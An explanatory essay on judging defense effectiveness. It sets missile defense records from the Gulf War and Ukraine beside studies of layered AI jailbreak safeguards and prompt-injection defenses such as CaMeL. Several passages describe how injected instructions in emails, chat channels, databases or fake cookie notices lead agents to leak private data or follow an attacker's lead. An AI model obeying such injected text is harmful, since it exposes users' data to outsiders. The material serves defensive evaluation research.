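$$0.8 \times (1 - 0.4^4) \approx 78\%.$$

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, gives the general formula. With $c$ for the chance of a shared failure, $k$ for each interceptor's chance of a hit when there is no shared failure, and $n$ for the number of interceptors,

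$$K = (1-c)\left[1-(1-k)^n\right].$$

Wilkening's examples of shared failures include losing track of the target, mistaking the warhead for a decoy, and a fault in the command system. Firing more interceptors shrinks $(1-k)^n$ but does not change $c$. In the example, going from four interceptors to eight raises the result only from 78.0% to 79.9%, and no number of interceptors can raise it above 80%. The Pentagon's requirement at the time was much stricter, and Wilkening interpreted it as a 95% chance that no more than one of 20 warheads would get through.

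An attack with ten warheads is harder to stop, because the defense has to hit every one. Four interceptors per warhead would use 40 of the 44 available, even if the defense wasted none on decoys. The chances are:

| Assumption | One warhead stopped | All ten stopped |
|---|---|---|
| All misses are independent | 97% | 77% |
| 20% chance that decoys fool every interceptor | 78% | 62% |

The 62% chance of stopping all ten warheads is based on the decoys working on every missile or on none, since a country would probably put the same kind of decoy on all ten. Wilkening's formula for several warheads treats each one independently, which gives $0.78^{10}$, or about 8%. An average of 2.2 warheads get through in both cases. But if the decoys work on all the missiles or none, there is a 20% chance that all ten warheads get through, and someone deciding whether to rely on the defense couldn't see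 that from the average.

Even the figures that assume interceptors succeed or fail independently are much less certain than they look, because nobody knows that each interceptor hits 60% of the time. If the true rate is anywhere from 36% to 81%, four interceptors fired at one warhead stop it between 83% and 99.9% of the time. The chance of stopping all ten warheads is then between 16% and 99%.

Grego (2017), in *No, Missile Defense Will Not Work 97% of the Time*, used the 40% to 50% hit rates from the test record at the time. At those rates, if four interceptors were fired at each of five missiles, at least one warhead would get through 28% to 50% of the time. Grego called this a best case because it assumed easy conditions, no confusion over decoys and no design flaw shared by the interceptors. Cirincione quotes the nuclear policy analyst James Acton, who also objected to assuming that interceptors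 fail independently.

The American Physical Society panel argues that using multiple interceptors doesn't improve performance when the cause of failure is a common design flaw or an inability to pick out the warhead. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists reported in 2016 that all 30 interceptors then in service were said to be susceptible to the same thruster problem. But a shared flaw doesn't always make every interceptor fail. If a weak part breaks in one flight out of ten, a second interceptor with the same part will usually work.

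Extra interceptors can also help against decoys if the defense aims them at different objects. If a warhead travels with 19 identical-looking balloons, a single interceptor has at most a 5% chance of hitting the warhead. Firing two interceptors at each object, each with a 60% chance of success, would stop the warhead 84% of the time but use 40 interceptors on one missile. The planned Next Generation Interceptor would reduce that number by carrying several kill vehicles. The panel also considered firing one interceptor, checking the result, and firing again only if necessary. That would use fewer interceptors, but the defense has never tested it and would need sensors that can distinguish a destroyed warhead from a destroyed decoy.

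### Do layered AI safeguards fail together?

Stacked AI safeguards also protect less when they fail together, and a formula shows how much less. Suppose two safeguards examine the same prompt, and attacks beat them with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$. The chance that an attack beats both is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each lets through 10% of attacks and the failures are unrelated, 1% get past both. If the correlation is 0.5, 5.5% do.

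Alotaibi and Ahmed studied how correlated real safeguards are. Their stack had seven safeguards: the guard model, a filter for improbable text, a check for odd strings of characters, two detectors that read the model's internal activity, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a method that scrambles copies of the prompt and takes a vote among the answers. The attacker knew which safeguards it was facing. On Vicuna, it succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguards, and five of the seven made no measurable difference. Scrambling reduced its success rate to 65%, and the guard model reduced it to 3%.

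Since the guard model did nearly all the work, the researchers also tested the other six as a stack. There are several ways to estimate how often attacks would beat it:

| Method | Success rate on Vicuna |
|---|---|
| Multiply the six separate rates, as if failures were independent | 14% |
| Count the attempts in which every safeguard failed when attacked separately | 47% |
| Attack the whole stack | 57% |
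| Attack only the strongest of the six | 65% |

The 14% figure was calculated from the separate rates, and it is badly wrong because the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests. Most of this overlap arose because some requests were easy to get Vicuna to answer, whatever safeguard was present. Allowing for this removed 71% of the average correlation. No pair of safeguards failed together measurably more often than two runs of the same attack succeeded together with no safeguard. So the study does not show that these safeguards share a technical weakness. For a developer, the effect is much the same as if they did, because the easy requests get past one safeguard after another.

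Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the safeguards, but luck in the attacker's search probably explains part of it. The 47% counts only requests on which the attacker succeeded in six separate searches, any of which might fail by chance, while the test of the whole stack required success in only one. The text filter and the character check, tested as a pair, show the same kind of gap, with 65% predicted and 72% measured, although together they blocked almost none of the attacker's prompts. Whatever the cause, a developer who relied on the separate tests would have expected the stack to be stronger than it was.

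The full stack of seven let through 2.3% of attacks, compared with 3.0% for the guard model alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. The full stack also refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while the guard model alone refused 26. Adding the other six layers therefore made the model much less useful without measurably improving safety against this attack.

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, reached a more favorable conclusion about combining defenses. They ran 19 attacks on models without added defenses and kept five effective ones of different kinds. They then narrowed 15 defenses to those that least harmed the models' ordinary answers, and tested these defenses, singly and in combination, against the five attacks. A pair of input filters cut the attacks' success by an average of 82.3%, and a pair of output filters cut it by 83.7%. Together, the four filters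 cut it by 94.6%. The strongest combination, which added a third output filter and a safety reminder in the prompt, cut it by 97.4%.

These are large gains, but smaller than they would be if the filters failed independently. The input filters alone left 17.7% of the attacks' original success rate and the output filters alone left 16.3%, so independent failures would leave about 2.9% (17.7% × 16.3%). Together, the filters left 5.4%, nearly twice as much. The 2.9% estimate is rough because each figure is an average over several attacks and two models.

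The strongest combination also did well on two newer models, cutting the attacks' success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while rejecting about 8% of harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. But Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked against undefended models. They acknowledge that they may have missed attacks aimed at a particular defense, and explain that choosing such attacks could look like cherry-picking. They also selected the defenses for each stage separately, which finds the best overall combination only if the stages don't affect one another.

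The two studies are compatible because they tested different defenses against different attackers. Luo and Han's best combinations contain several filters that judge the meaning of the text, while the stack that performed poorly for Alotaibi and Ahmed left out its only guard model. Luo and Han's results are good evidence that layers help against known attacks, but a developer worried about attackers who study the service would need to repeat the test with attacks designed to beat the whole stack.

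### What statistics can still do

A bound on a filter's failure rate is useful if it is stated for a specific attack. The filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts that contained a particular string of characters, so by the rule of three it probably lets through no more than 3% of such prompts. It blocked none of the 100 prompts that the sentence-building program had written to read fluently. A developer could reasonably keep the filter for the first kind of attack, which people can copy easily, and rely on a different defense for the second.

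Testers can also compare two versions of a system under the same attack, often with fewer tests than they would need to measure either one precisely. Alotaibi and Ahmed matched the attempts on Vicuna with and without the scrambling safeguard. Most pairs ended the same way, so they don't show which version is safer. In the other 58 pairs, the attack succeeded only without the safeguard 43 times and only with it 15 times. If the safeguard made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen about three times in 10,000. The safeguard therefore helped against this attacker, but it might make the system more vulnerable to another.

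Tests support the firmest conclusions when a safeguard fails, because an opponent can reuse an attack that worked. Alotaibi and Ahmed beat the stack of six safeguards in 57% of attempts, with a 95% interval of 51% to 62%. An opponent who runs the same attack on similar requests can expect to succeed at least about half the time.

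## Using guarantees that come from a system's design

A designer can sometimes show that a whole class of attacks cannot work, whatever the opponent does. This can rule out attacks that nobody thought to try, which tests cannot do.

Web developers used a guarantee of this kind against SQL injection, an attack on databases. Many websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into a database command, so a visitor could type text that the database would run as part of the command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers solved this by setting the command's structure before adding the visitor's text, rather than by getting better at recognizing malicious text. The database could then no longer mistake the visitor's text for part of the command. Prompt injection similarly confuses instructions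 with data, but ordinary language has no grammar that separates the two, so a design has to separate them outside the AI model.

### What the argument needs

The designer has to state precisely what cannot happen, specify the attacker, and show that the system in use matches the one analyzed. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which Alice asks an AI agent to summarize an email. The agent has looked up her account number for the task and can also open web pages. The email comes from an attacker and contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the number, which would give the attacker the number if the agent obeyed.

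"The attacker learns nothing about Alice's data" is a precise property, but it would rule out many useful agents, such as one that tells people when Alice is free to meet. Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. Let $L(X)$ be the set of pairs of possible secrets that an attacker can tell apart by sending something to system $X$ and watching what comes back. The agent is secure if

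$$L(\text{agent}) \subseteq L(\text{reference}).$$

Even a property this precise can miss a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent lets anyone guess Alice's PIN once and answers yes or no. An attacker could tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them. If an injection then makes the real agent send the whole PIN, the attacker can't tell apart any pair of PINs that the reference agent didn't already let them tell apart, so the real agent still counts as secure. A gatekeeper, the software that allows or blocks each action, would also satisfy the property by blocking everything, so testers have to measure usefulness separately.

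Dongol proved that one rule is enough to prevent leaks for any plan. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the gatekeeper permanently withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could use. No wording of the email can then cause a leak, provided that each injected instruction triggers only one action and that the moment when the model follows it doesn't depend on the secrets.

The result also depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and an injected instruction tells the agent to send private data instead. The gatekeeper blocks this unless the data is identical to the approved reply, in which case the reply goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only the message learns nothing from this, but one who can also see when it was sent learns whether the data matched the reply.

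Finally, the running system has to meet seven conditions. For instance, the gatekeeper must be the model's only way to reach a tool, and displaying a summary must not load an image from the attacker's website. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders doesn't count as a trusted source.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL is the best-known design of this kind for AI agents. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, building on an idea from the programmer Simon Willison. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a simple example, in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting:

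1. A "privileged" AI model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program. It has not seen the chat messages and never will.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. A "quarantined" AI model reads the messages and extracts Bob's address. It has no tools, so it can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags the address with where it came from and who may read it. Anything the program computes from the address inherits those tags.
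5. Before the message goes out, a security policy checks the address and its tags, and allows or blocks the action.

An instruction hidden in the chat cannot add a step to the plan, however the attacker words it, because the model that writes the plan never reads the chat. Unlike the filters that adaptive attackers got past, this protection does not depend on recognizing malicious text. But the hidden instruction can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. Only the policy in the last step can stop that, so this part of the guarantee depends on how good the policies are.

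According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection of the kind it aims to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as many tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for.

Later tests found larger drops in task completion. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two AI models. Turning on CaMeL's policies reduced the number of completed runs from 32 to 18 out of 48 with one model, and from 34 to 18 with the other. These researchers have built a competing system, but their explanation that such strict policies make many tasks impossible is plausible.

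In the same runs, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on. About 99% of attacks therefore failed with the separation alone. Adding the policies stopped the remaining 1% but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half. However, an opponent who can choose the attack would choose from that 1%. In two of the five successes, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model then wrote a program that let the file's contents determine which of all the tools to use, which gave control back to the attacker.

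AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. CaMeL was far less useful on the paper's own 60 tasks, which all require this. Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen have the same difficulty, because they normally decide each click after seeing the result of the last one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the planner write branches in advance for everything the screen might show, and the resulting agent kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.

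The loss in task success is smaller with better models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate on one set of tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

By design, CaMeL also does not address some harms. A poisoned document can still produce a misleading summary, because writing the summary involves no forbidden action. CaMeL treats the user's own input as trusted, so an attacker can defeat the separation by tricking the user into pasting in malicious text. When a task requires acting on untrusted text, CaMeL can ask the user to approve the action, but people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

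### A proven limit and a measured defense

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, keeps what the author could prove apart from what the author could only measure. The system ranks each input by the channel it arrives on: the operator's instructions first, then the user's request, then documents, then web pages. Anything derived from several inputs gets the lowest rank among them:

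$$\text{rank}(v) = \min_i \text{rank}(x_i).$$

Ordinary software takes the task from the highest-ranked channel and permits an outside action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. The rules use the ranks and ignore the wording, which keeps the number of cases manageable. Shkolnikov checked 8,729 configurations and found none in which untrusted input could change the task or authorize an action. Adding inputs can only lower the minimum rank, so the result extends to chains of any length.

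The proof does not cover the text of the answer. To protect the answer, the system has an AI model rewrite untrusted material as plain statements of fact, then labels each block by rank. With this protection, the model resisted 94% of injections on new material, up from 27%, and did 73% of ordinary tasks well, down from 77%. In one failure, the model was asked to summarize the relationship between two characters but followed the injected instruction and wrote a haiku about them instead.

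Shkolnikov then attacked the system adaptively, using a second AI model that had up to ten tries at each of 30 scenarios. The best-informed attackers had a replica of the defense's rewriting stage, and the system resisted them in 87% of scenarios. The 95% interval, 70% to 95%, is too wide to tell whether adapting helped. Attackers who saw only the answers did equally well, although a stronger model helped them by judging whether each attempt had worked. Shkolnikov designed the system and attacked it with a fairly small model, so a better attacker might well succeed more often.

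None of the 12 attempts to authorize an action succeeded, but this is very weak evidence that such attacks fail, because 12 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 22%. The proof is the reason to believe they fail. The attempts mainly check that the software follows the rules the proof describes.

### Why nobody can prove that jailbreaks fail

These proofs depend on where a piece of text came from, which software can record, so the system doesn't have to decide whether the text is malicious. Knowing the source doesn't help against a jailbreak, because the request comes from the user, whose instructions the assistant is supposed to follow. If the same jailbreak arrives on a web page, Shkolnikov's system treats it as a prompt injection, and the limit on actions still holds.

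To rule out jailbreaks, a developer would have to prove that for every possible input $x$, the answer $f(x)$ is outside the set $H$ of harmful answers. Nobody can write down $H$, because a paragraph on how a poison acts might help a murderer or a nurse, and may be harmless alone but dangerous after nine related ones. The developer could instead define $H$ as whatever a particular classifier flags, and guarantee that no such answer reaches the user. But attackers would then look for harmful answers that the classifier doesn't flag.

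A system's design can provide narrower guarantees. An assistant that can only return passages from an approved library cannot reveal anything outside it, but it can do little of what a chatbot normally does. An assistant with no connection to a laboratory's ordering system cannot order chemicals, though it can still explain what to order.

### Decoys in air and in space

Physics provides a similar argument about missile defense. Air slows an object of mass $m$ and frontal area $A$ at the rate

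$$a = \frac{\rho v^2 C_d A}{2m},$$

where $\rho$ is the density of the air, $v$ the object's speed and $C_d$ a number that depends on its shape. A balloon that copies a warhead's size and shape differs only in $m$. If the warhead weighs 500 kilograms and the balloon one, air slows the balloon 500 times as strongly at the same speed, and it soon falls behind. In space $\rho$ is practically zero, and gravity accelerates heavy and light objects equally, so the two travel together.

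A defense that waits until the warhead is well inside the atmosphere therefore doesn't have to deal with light decoys, however the attacker paints or heats them. The attacker can build heavier decoys, but these use up the missile's payload. A decoy with the same shape as the warhead and a tenth of its frontal area needs a tenth of the warhead's mass, or 50 kilograms, to slow down at the same rate, so ten of them weigh as much as another warhead.

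This argument covers only light decoys, not warheads that maneuver or arrive in large numbers. Waiting also leaves the defense about a minute or less to act, so each battery can protect only a small area. Covering a country would take a great many batteries.

The physics can matter more than the test record in deciding which system to trust against light decoys. Suppose one defense has hit 20 out of 20 targets in space, all beside balloons that were easy to tell apart from the targets, and another has hit 15 out of 20 inside the atmosphere. If effective balloons would cut the first defense's chance of picking out the warhead to 20%, it will stop about 20% of real warheads, while the second will stop about 75% of those it can reach.

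The same physics counts against Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Since the objects' paths in space don't reveal which is the warhead, the system has to rely on differences in how they look or how they spin and wobble, which the attacker can try to remove. The system could still work, because an attacker may be unable to build decoys that match the warhead in every respect. But anyone who claims that it works against good decoys should be able to say which difference the sensors use and why an attacker couldn't remove it.

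### How guarantees fail

Using a system in a new way can make one of its designer's assumptions false. CaMeL assumes that the user's instructions are trustworthy. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents, one of which gave orders to the others, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. A malicious instruction hidden in the applicant database passed through the first two agents as data. The coordinating agent then included it in its request to the third, which treated that request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Each agent had worked as designed, although the researchers had set no security policies, and a good one might have blocked the email. They fixed the problem by sending instructions and data between agents separately. None of their 949 test attacks then succeeded on any of the five models.

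The property does not cover some other attacks. Foerster and colleagues describe "branch steering", in which the attacker adds nothing to the plan but influences which part of it the agent follows. For example, a plan for using a website usually includes closing any cookie notice, so an attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. The agent clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defense that blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from published collections, but that result comes from a static evaluation and is not a guarantee.

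The software may also fail to do what the design requires. Garby and colleagues found such a fault in how CaMeL's interpreter tracks secrets. Suppose a program first records that a customer is rich, then changes the record only if the account balance is low. The interpreter marks the record as secret only when the program changes it, so if the balance is high, the record stays public even though it reveals that the balance is high. They found another leak in the loop that reruns a failed program. Whether a policy blocked a run can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret, and 20 such facts are enough to work out a balance of up to a million dollars. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL's plans are hard to check in advance because they are written in a form of Python, a very flexible language.

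Garby and colleagues responded by writing an interpreter whose security proofs a computer has checked. The proofs apply to the same software that runs the agent, which closes most of the gap between the design and its implementation. Two of 1,296 attacks on their agent still succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The proofs did not rule this out because the agent had permission to act on the file.

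A red team testing such a system should therefore focus on the assumptions and on whatever the proof leaves out. Narisetty and colleagues tried this on Progent, which limits an agent's tools with strict rules but lets an AI model write and update those rules, by attacking that model. A standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while their adapted attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack was probably weak, since they suspect that disguising the request also made the agent less likely to carry it out. They have not yet tried an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow.

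## Reading results from real opponents

Real opponents try attacks that no tester planned, and some of their surprises are accidental. The PAC-2 was a version of the Patriot missile modified to stop short-range ballistic missiles. According to the US Army, it succeeded in every engineering test before the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq then attacked with Soviet Scuds that its engineers had altered to fly about twice as far. These missiles tended to break up on the way down, so the warhead arrived with a stream of debris and sometimes spiraled as it fell. This had the same effect as adding decoys and making the warhead maneuver, though Iraq apparently didn't intend it.

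Combat also supplies far more attacks than a test range can. But nobody controls the conditions or agrees beforehand on how to score the results, and the crews who operate the defense have more urgent work than collecting data.

### Patriot in the Gulf War

The 1991 Gulf War was the first combat use of a ballistic missile defense. About 80 Scuds came down in or near Israel and Saudi Arabia, and Patriot crews fired at about 44 of them, according to Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999), in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*. On February 15, President Bush visited Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, and said, "Forty-two Scuds engaged, 41 intercepted!", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. The Army put the success rate at 96% in March 1991, then lowered it to 69% that May and 59% in April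 1992. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* reports that in the last revision, the Army lowered its claim from more than 80% to 70% for Saudi Arabia and from 50% to 40% for Israel.

The first claims relied partly on the Patriot's own computer, which reported a "probable kill" when a missile exploded where the computer had calculated the Scud would be. It would record a kill even if the missile exploded at up to six times the maximum distance from which it could destroy the warhead. The computer could also be tracking the wrong object. At least 45% of the 158 Patriots fired went after debris or false targets, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. Television viewers took explosions in the sky for hits, but a Patriot also self-destructs when it misses.

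After the war, the Army relied heavily on damage reports from the ground. In a review for Congress, *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness*, Hildreth (1992) found that the Army had treated the absence of reported damage as proof that a Patriot had destroyed the warhead. This inference works only if someone has searched for damage. Davis (1992), in *Operation Desert Storm*, told Congress on behalf of GAO that the main damage study for Saudi Arabia covered about a third of the engagements there and depended on one engineer, who worked in the country for 24 days and reached each site days or weeks after the impact. People had often filled in the craters by then, and some military units had never searched for damage. If a defense stopped none of ten warheads and searchers found only four craters, the Army's rule would put its success rate at 60%.

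The rule makes more sense in a city, because people there would notice several hundred pounds of explosive going off. Charles Zraket, a former president of the research organization MITRE, told the committee that more than 30 Scuds had fallen in each of the inhabited areas without catastrophic damage, so something must have been preventing it. His argument is reasonable, but the cause need not have been the Patriot. The committee noted that some Scuds had broken up and landed as duds, or burned only partly, when no Patriot crew had fired at them. If a crew had fired at one of those Scuds, the Army could have counted it as a success.

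### What counts as an intercept

The Army scored each engagement as a warhead kill, a mission kill or no kill. A warhead kill meant that the warhead exploded or burned in the air, or became a dud. A mission kill meant that the Patriot diverted the Scud and the Scud did no significant damage in the defended area. Patriot officials told GAO that an Israeli assessment was stricter and counted any explosion on the ground as a failure.

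Both definitions are defensible. An engineer who wants to improve the Patriot's fuse needs to know whether it destroyed the warhead. People in the city below also care about the rest of the missile, since the Army itself described the Scud's fuel tank as capable of significant damage when it fell. And someone guarding a small airfield might be satisfied if the warhead landed in the desert. But "intercepted" could mean any of these, or only that a Patriot had exploded nearby, and the choice changed the result enormously:

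| What counts as a success | Share of engagements |
|---|---|
| The Patriot destroyed, disabled or diverted the warhead, in the Army's judgment | 59% |
| It destroyed or disabled the warhead, in the Army's judgment | 52% |
| The same, and the Army had high confidence | 25% |
| The same, and GAO found strong evidence | 9% |

The last row comes from GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992), a written report that followed the testimony. Strong evidence included a recovered Scud with Patriot fragments in it, or radar data showing that the Scud had slowed sharply and shed debris. Another 16% had weaker support, such as tracking data showing a Patriot coming close. The 9% is the share that GAO thought the Army could support well, not an estimate of the share of warheads the Patriots destroyed, which could be higher.

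Hildreth suggested adding "probable kill", "probable miss" and "unknown" to the scoring. This would have helped, because making scorers choose between success and failure hides a lot of uncertainty in the total.

### The television videos

In *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993), Lewis and Postol, two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, analyzed news footage that the Army had ignored. The footage showed 33 attempts to hit a Scud, about 38% of all the attempts in the war.

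A Patriot's fireball stops almost at once in the air, so it marks a fixed point in the picture. The Scud keeps moving at about 2.1 kilometers per second, and the camera records 30 frames per second, so between frames the Scud travels about

$$\frac{2{,}100}{30} = 70 \text{ meters}.$$

Lewis and Postol measured the gap between the Scud and the fireball and divided it by the distance the Scud moved in one frame. Over Riyadh on January 26, 1991, the gap was about nine times that distance. If the Patriot exploded on or near the Scud's path, the camera's angle shortened both distances equally, and the real gap was about 630 meters. A Patriot has to explode within a few meters of the warhead to have a good chance of destroying it.

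Lewis and Postol called an attempt a clear miss only if the gap was at least about three times the distance moved in a frame. On average, the gap was about ten times that distance. Some Patriots appeared to hit, but Lewis and Postol found no clear evidence that any had destroyed a warhead.

Experts told GAO that nobody could judge the Patriot from such footage. According to GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992), they objected that test ranges use cameras that record 120 to 250 frames per second, and that one camera cannot establish how far a missile missed by. GAO did no technical review of the videos. Sullivan and colleagues examined the method and concluded that these objections were correct but mostly irrelevant. Blurry film can show a miss of several hundred meters, even though it can't distinguish a miss of five meters from one of 20.

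By then Lewis and Postol had scored between 27 and 29 engagements and counted 26 to 28 as failures. The Army counted 18 failures in the whole war, so even if every engagement missing from the videos was a success, the two counts can't both be right.

Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman (1999), in *Response to Science & Global Security Article "Technical Debate over Patriot Performance"*, replied that the video analysts' rules made success almost impossible. Stein and Kantelis worked for Raytheon. They sorted 29 scored events by the best evidence for failure:

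| Best evidence that the Patriot failed | Events |
|---|---|
| Extensive damage on the ground | 8 |
| Every attempt on film was a clear miss | 4 |
| A bright object left the fireball apparently unchanged | 3 |
| A flash on the ground | 12 |
| Other reasons | 2 |

Stein and colleagues accepted only the eight failures in the first row. They argued that a disabled warhead could keep falling as a bright dot and flash on hitting the ground, even without exploding. They also said that for two of the four events in the second row, searchers had found Scud debris with holes from Patriot fragments or Patriot parts in it. Sullivan and colleagues had judged that the flashes matched those the Scud's explosive would produce, but had not considered flashes from the force of impact alone.

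The two sides therefore agreed on very little. If about four engagements have strong evidence of success and eight are undisputed failures, the other 32 are open to argument, and the success rate could be from 9% to 82%. The low end is more likely. Israel searched for damage more quickly and systematically than the US Army did in Saudi Arabia, and its wartime defense minister and military chief of staff both later said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. The evidence never adequately supported the Army's figure of 59%. Nobody can now determine the exact rate because the crews did not routinely run data recorders, apparently because they feared the recorders would make the system malfunction.

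### Adaptation in Ukraine

Russia has had years to learn how the Patriot works in combat, while Iraq had only six weeks. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles had fallen from 37% in August to 6% in September, and officials said that Russia had changed its missiles to evade the Patriot. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had already said, in a statement quoted in TWZ's *Ukraine's Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*, that Russian missiles could now maneuver instead of following a predictable path. In one attack that June, Ukraine shot down one ballistic missile out of seven.

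The longer record is less clear than the fall from 37% to 6%, which looks like a clear case of an opponent adapting. *Iskander*, an analysis from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, covers attacks from September 2022 to October 24, 2025 with two related missiles, the ground-launched Iskander and the air-launched Kinzhal. Ukraine intercepted 227 of 939 missiles, or 24%, and intercepted none in 273 of 345 attacks.

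The outcomes of many of those 273 attacks may depend only on where the Patriots were. Ukraine had about six Patriot batteries, and a missile aimed at an undefended town will get through however well the Patriot works. A fair measure of the Patriot would therefore count only missiles that its crews could have engaged, but a fair measure of how well Ukraine is protected would count every missile, because an attacker who can find undefended targets doesn't need to beat the defense.

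The interceptions also came in clusters. From June to September 2025, Ukraine shot down 67 of 179 missiles in 50 attacks, but 52 of the 67 interceptions came in six engagements, and in 36 attacks it stopped nothing. One or two good nights can therefore double a month's rate. RUSI's figure for all four months is also 37%, which is consistent with the reported collapse in September only if Ukraine intercepted more than 37% in June and July, or if the two counts covered different missiles.

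That summer's interception rate was also unusually high. Earlier in 2025 Ukraine had stopped only 20 of 128 missiles, or 16%. From October 1 to 24 it stopped 14 of 78, or 18%, so part of the autumn decline was a return to the earlier level. Russian adaptation alone also doesn't easily explain the timing, since a Ukrainian Air Force spokesman was already describing maneuvers and new decoys in May, before the summer improvement. The defenders may have adjusted in the summer, and Russia may then have adjusted again. RUSI still finds a downward trend since about 2024 in places known to have a Patriot, which is the best evidence that the Russian changes mattered.

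RUSI considers three explanations for the latest decline:

- Russia may be firing the missiles on a steeper path. They would come down faster, and the force available for turning rises with the square of speed, so a missile at twice the speed can turn with four times the force. A steeper path costs range, which fits with recent attacks on targets near Russian-held territory. However, the newest Patriot interceptor has hit much faster targets in tests.
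- Russia may have improved the decoys that the Iskander can release. This would fit reports of a software update, but RUSI found no direct evidence for it.
- Russia may be overwhelming the defense with many missiles at once. RUSI finds this unconvincing, because Russia has done so throughout the war and Ukraine seems to do better against larger groups of Iskanders.

Engineers can't tell from the interception rate whether an opponent's missiles are turning faster or using better decoys. They need to know which, because the first calls for better guidance and the second for better discrimination between decoys and warheads.

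### Ukraine's figures for 2026

Ukraine's defense ministry reported that Ukraine stopped 40% of ballistic missiles in June 2026, according to Радіо Свобода's *Міноборони*. Two months later, Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) described a worsening situation. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports that the rate for September through November was 8%, based on the Kyiv Post's count of 26 interceptions in Ukrainian Air Force data. The 331 launches used to calculate that rate are an estimate by researchers who use public sources, according to 24 Канал's *Українська ППО збила лише 8% російської балістики за три місяці* (2026).

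| Period | Ballistic missiles stopped |
|---|---|
| 2025, before the summer | 16% |
| June to September 2025 | 37% |
| October 1 to 24, 2025 | 18% |
| June 2026 | 40% |
| September to November 2026 | About 8% |

These counts don't all include the same types of missile, but the swings are too large for that to be the main reason. The Kyiv Post linked the 8% to a shortage of Patriot interceptors. A crew without interceptors can't stop any missiles, so the figure doesn't mean that Patriots missed 92% of the time. Exhausting the defender's supply is still an effective tactic, and it doesn't require better missiles.

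Results still varied widely from one attack to another. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Resumes Intercepting Russian Iskander-M/KN-23 Missiles* (2026) reports that Ukraine shot down seven missiles on the night of August 27. In September, a month covered by the 8% figure, President Zelensky said that Ukraine had stopped 60% of the ballistic missiles in one attack on Kyiv, according to Militarnyi's *Zelensky* (2026).

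News reports also give much higher success rates. Ukraine claimed a rate of nearly 90% for March 2026 (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase*) and 89% for June, when it stopped 40% of ballistic missiles. These rates include drones, which are much easier to shoot down and far more numerous. Ракурс's *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет* cites NATO's count of about 8,150 drones and 211 missiles launched in May. Stopping 90% of those drones would give Ukraine an overall rate of 88% if it stopped none of the missiles and 90% if it stopped all of them, so the overall rate contains almost no information about missiles.

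Even the basic counts are uncertain. CSIS's *Breaking Down Russian Missile Salvos* found an overall rate of 84.1% up to October 2024, counting drones and missiles that went missing as well as those shot down. It also warns that the data come from Ukrainian military accounts, and that both sides in a war may have reasons to exaggerate or conceal.

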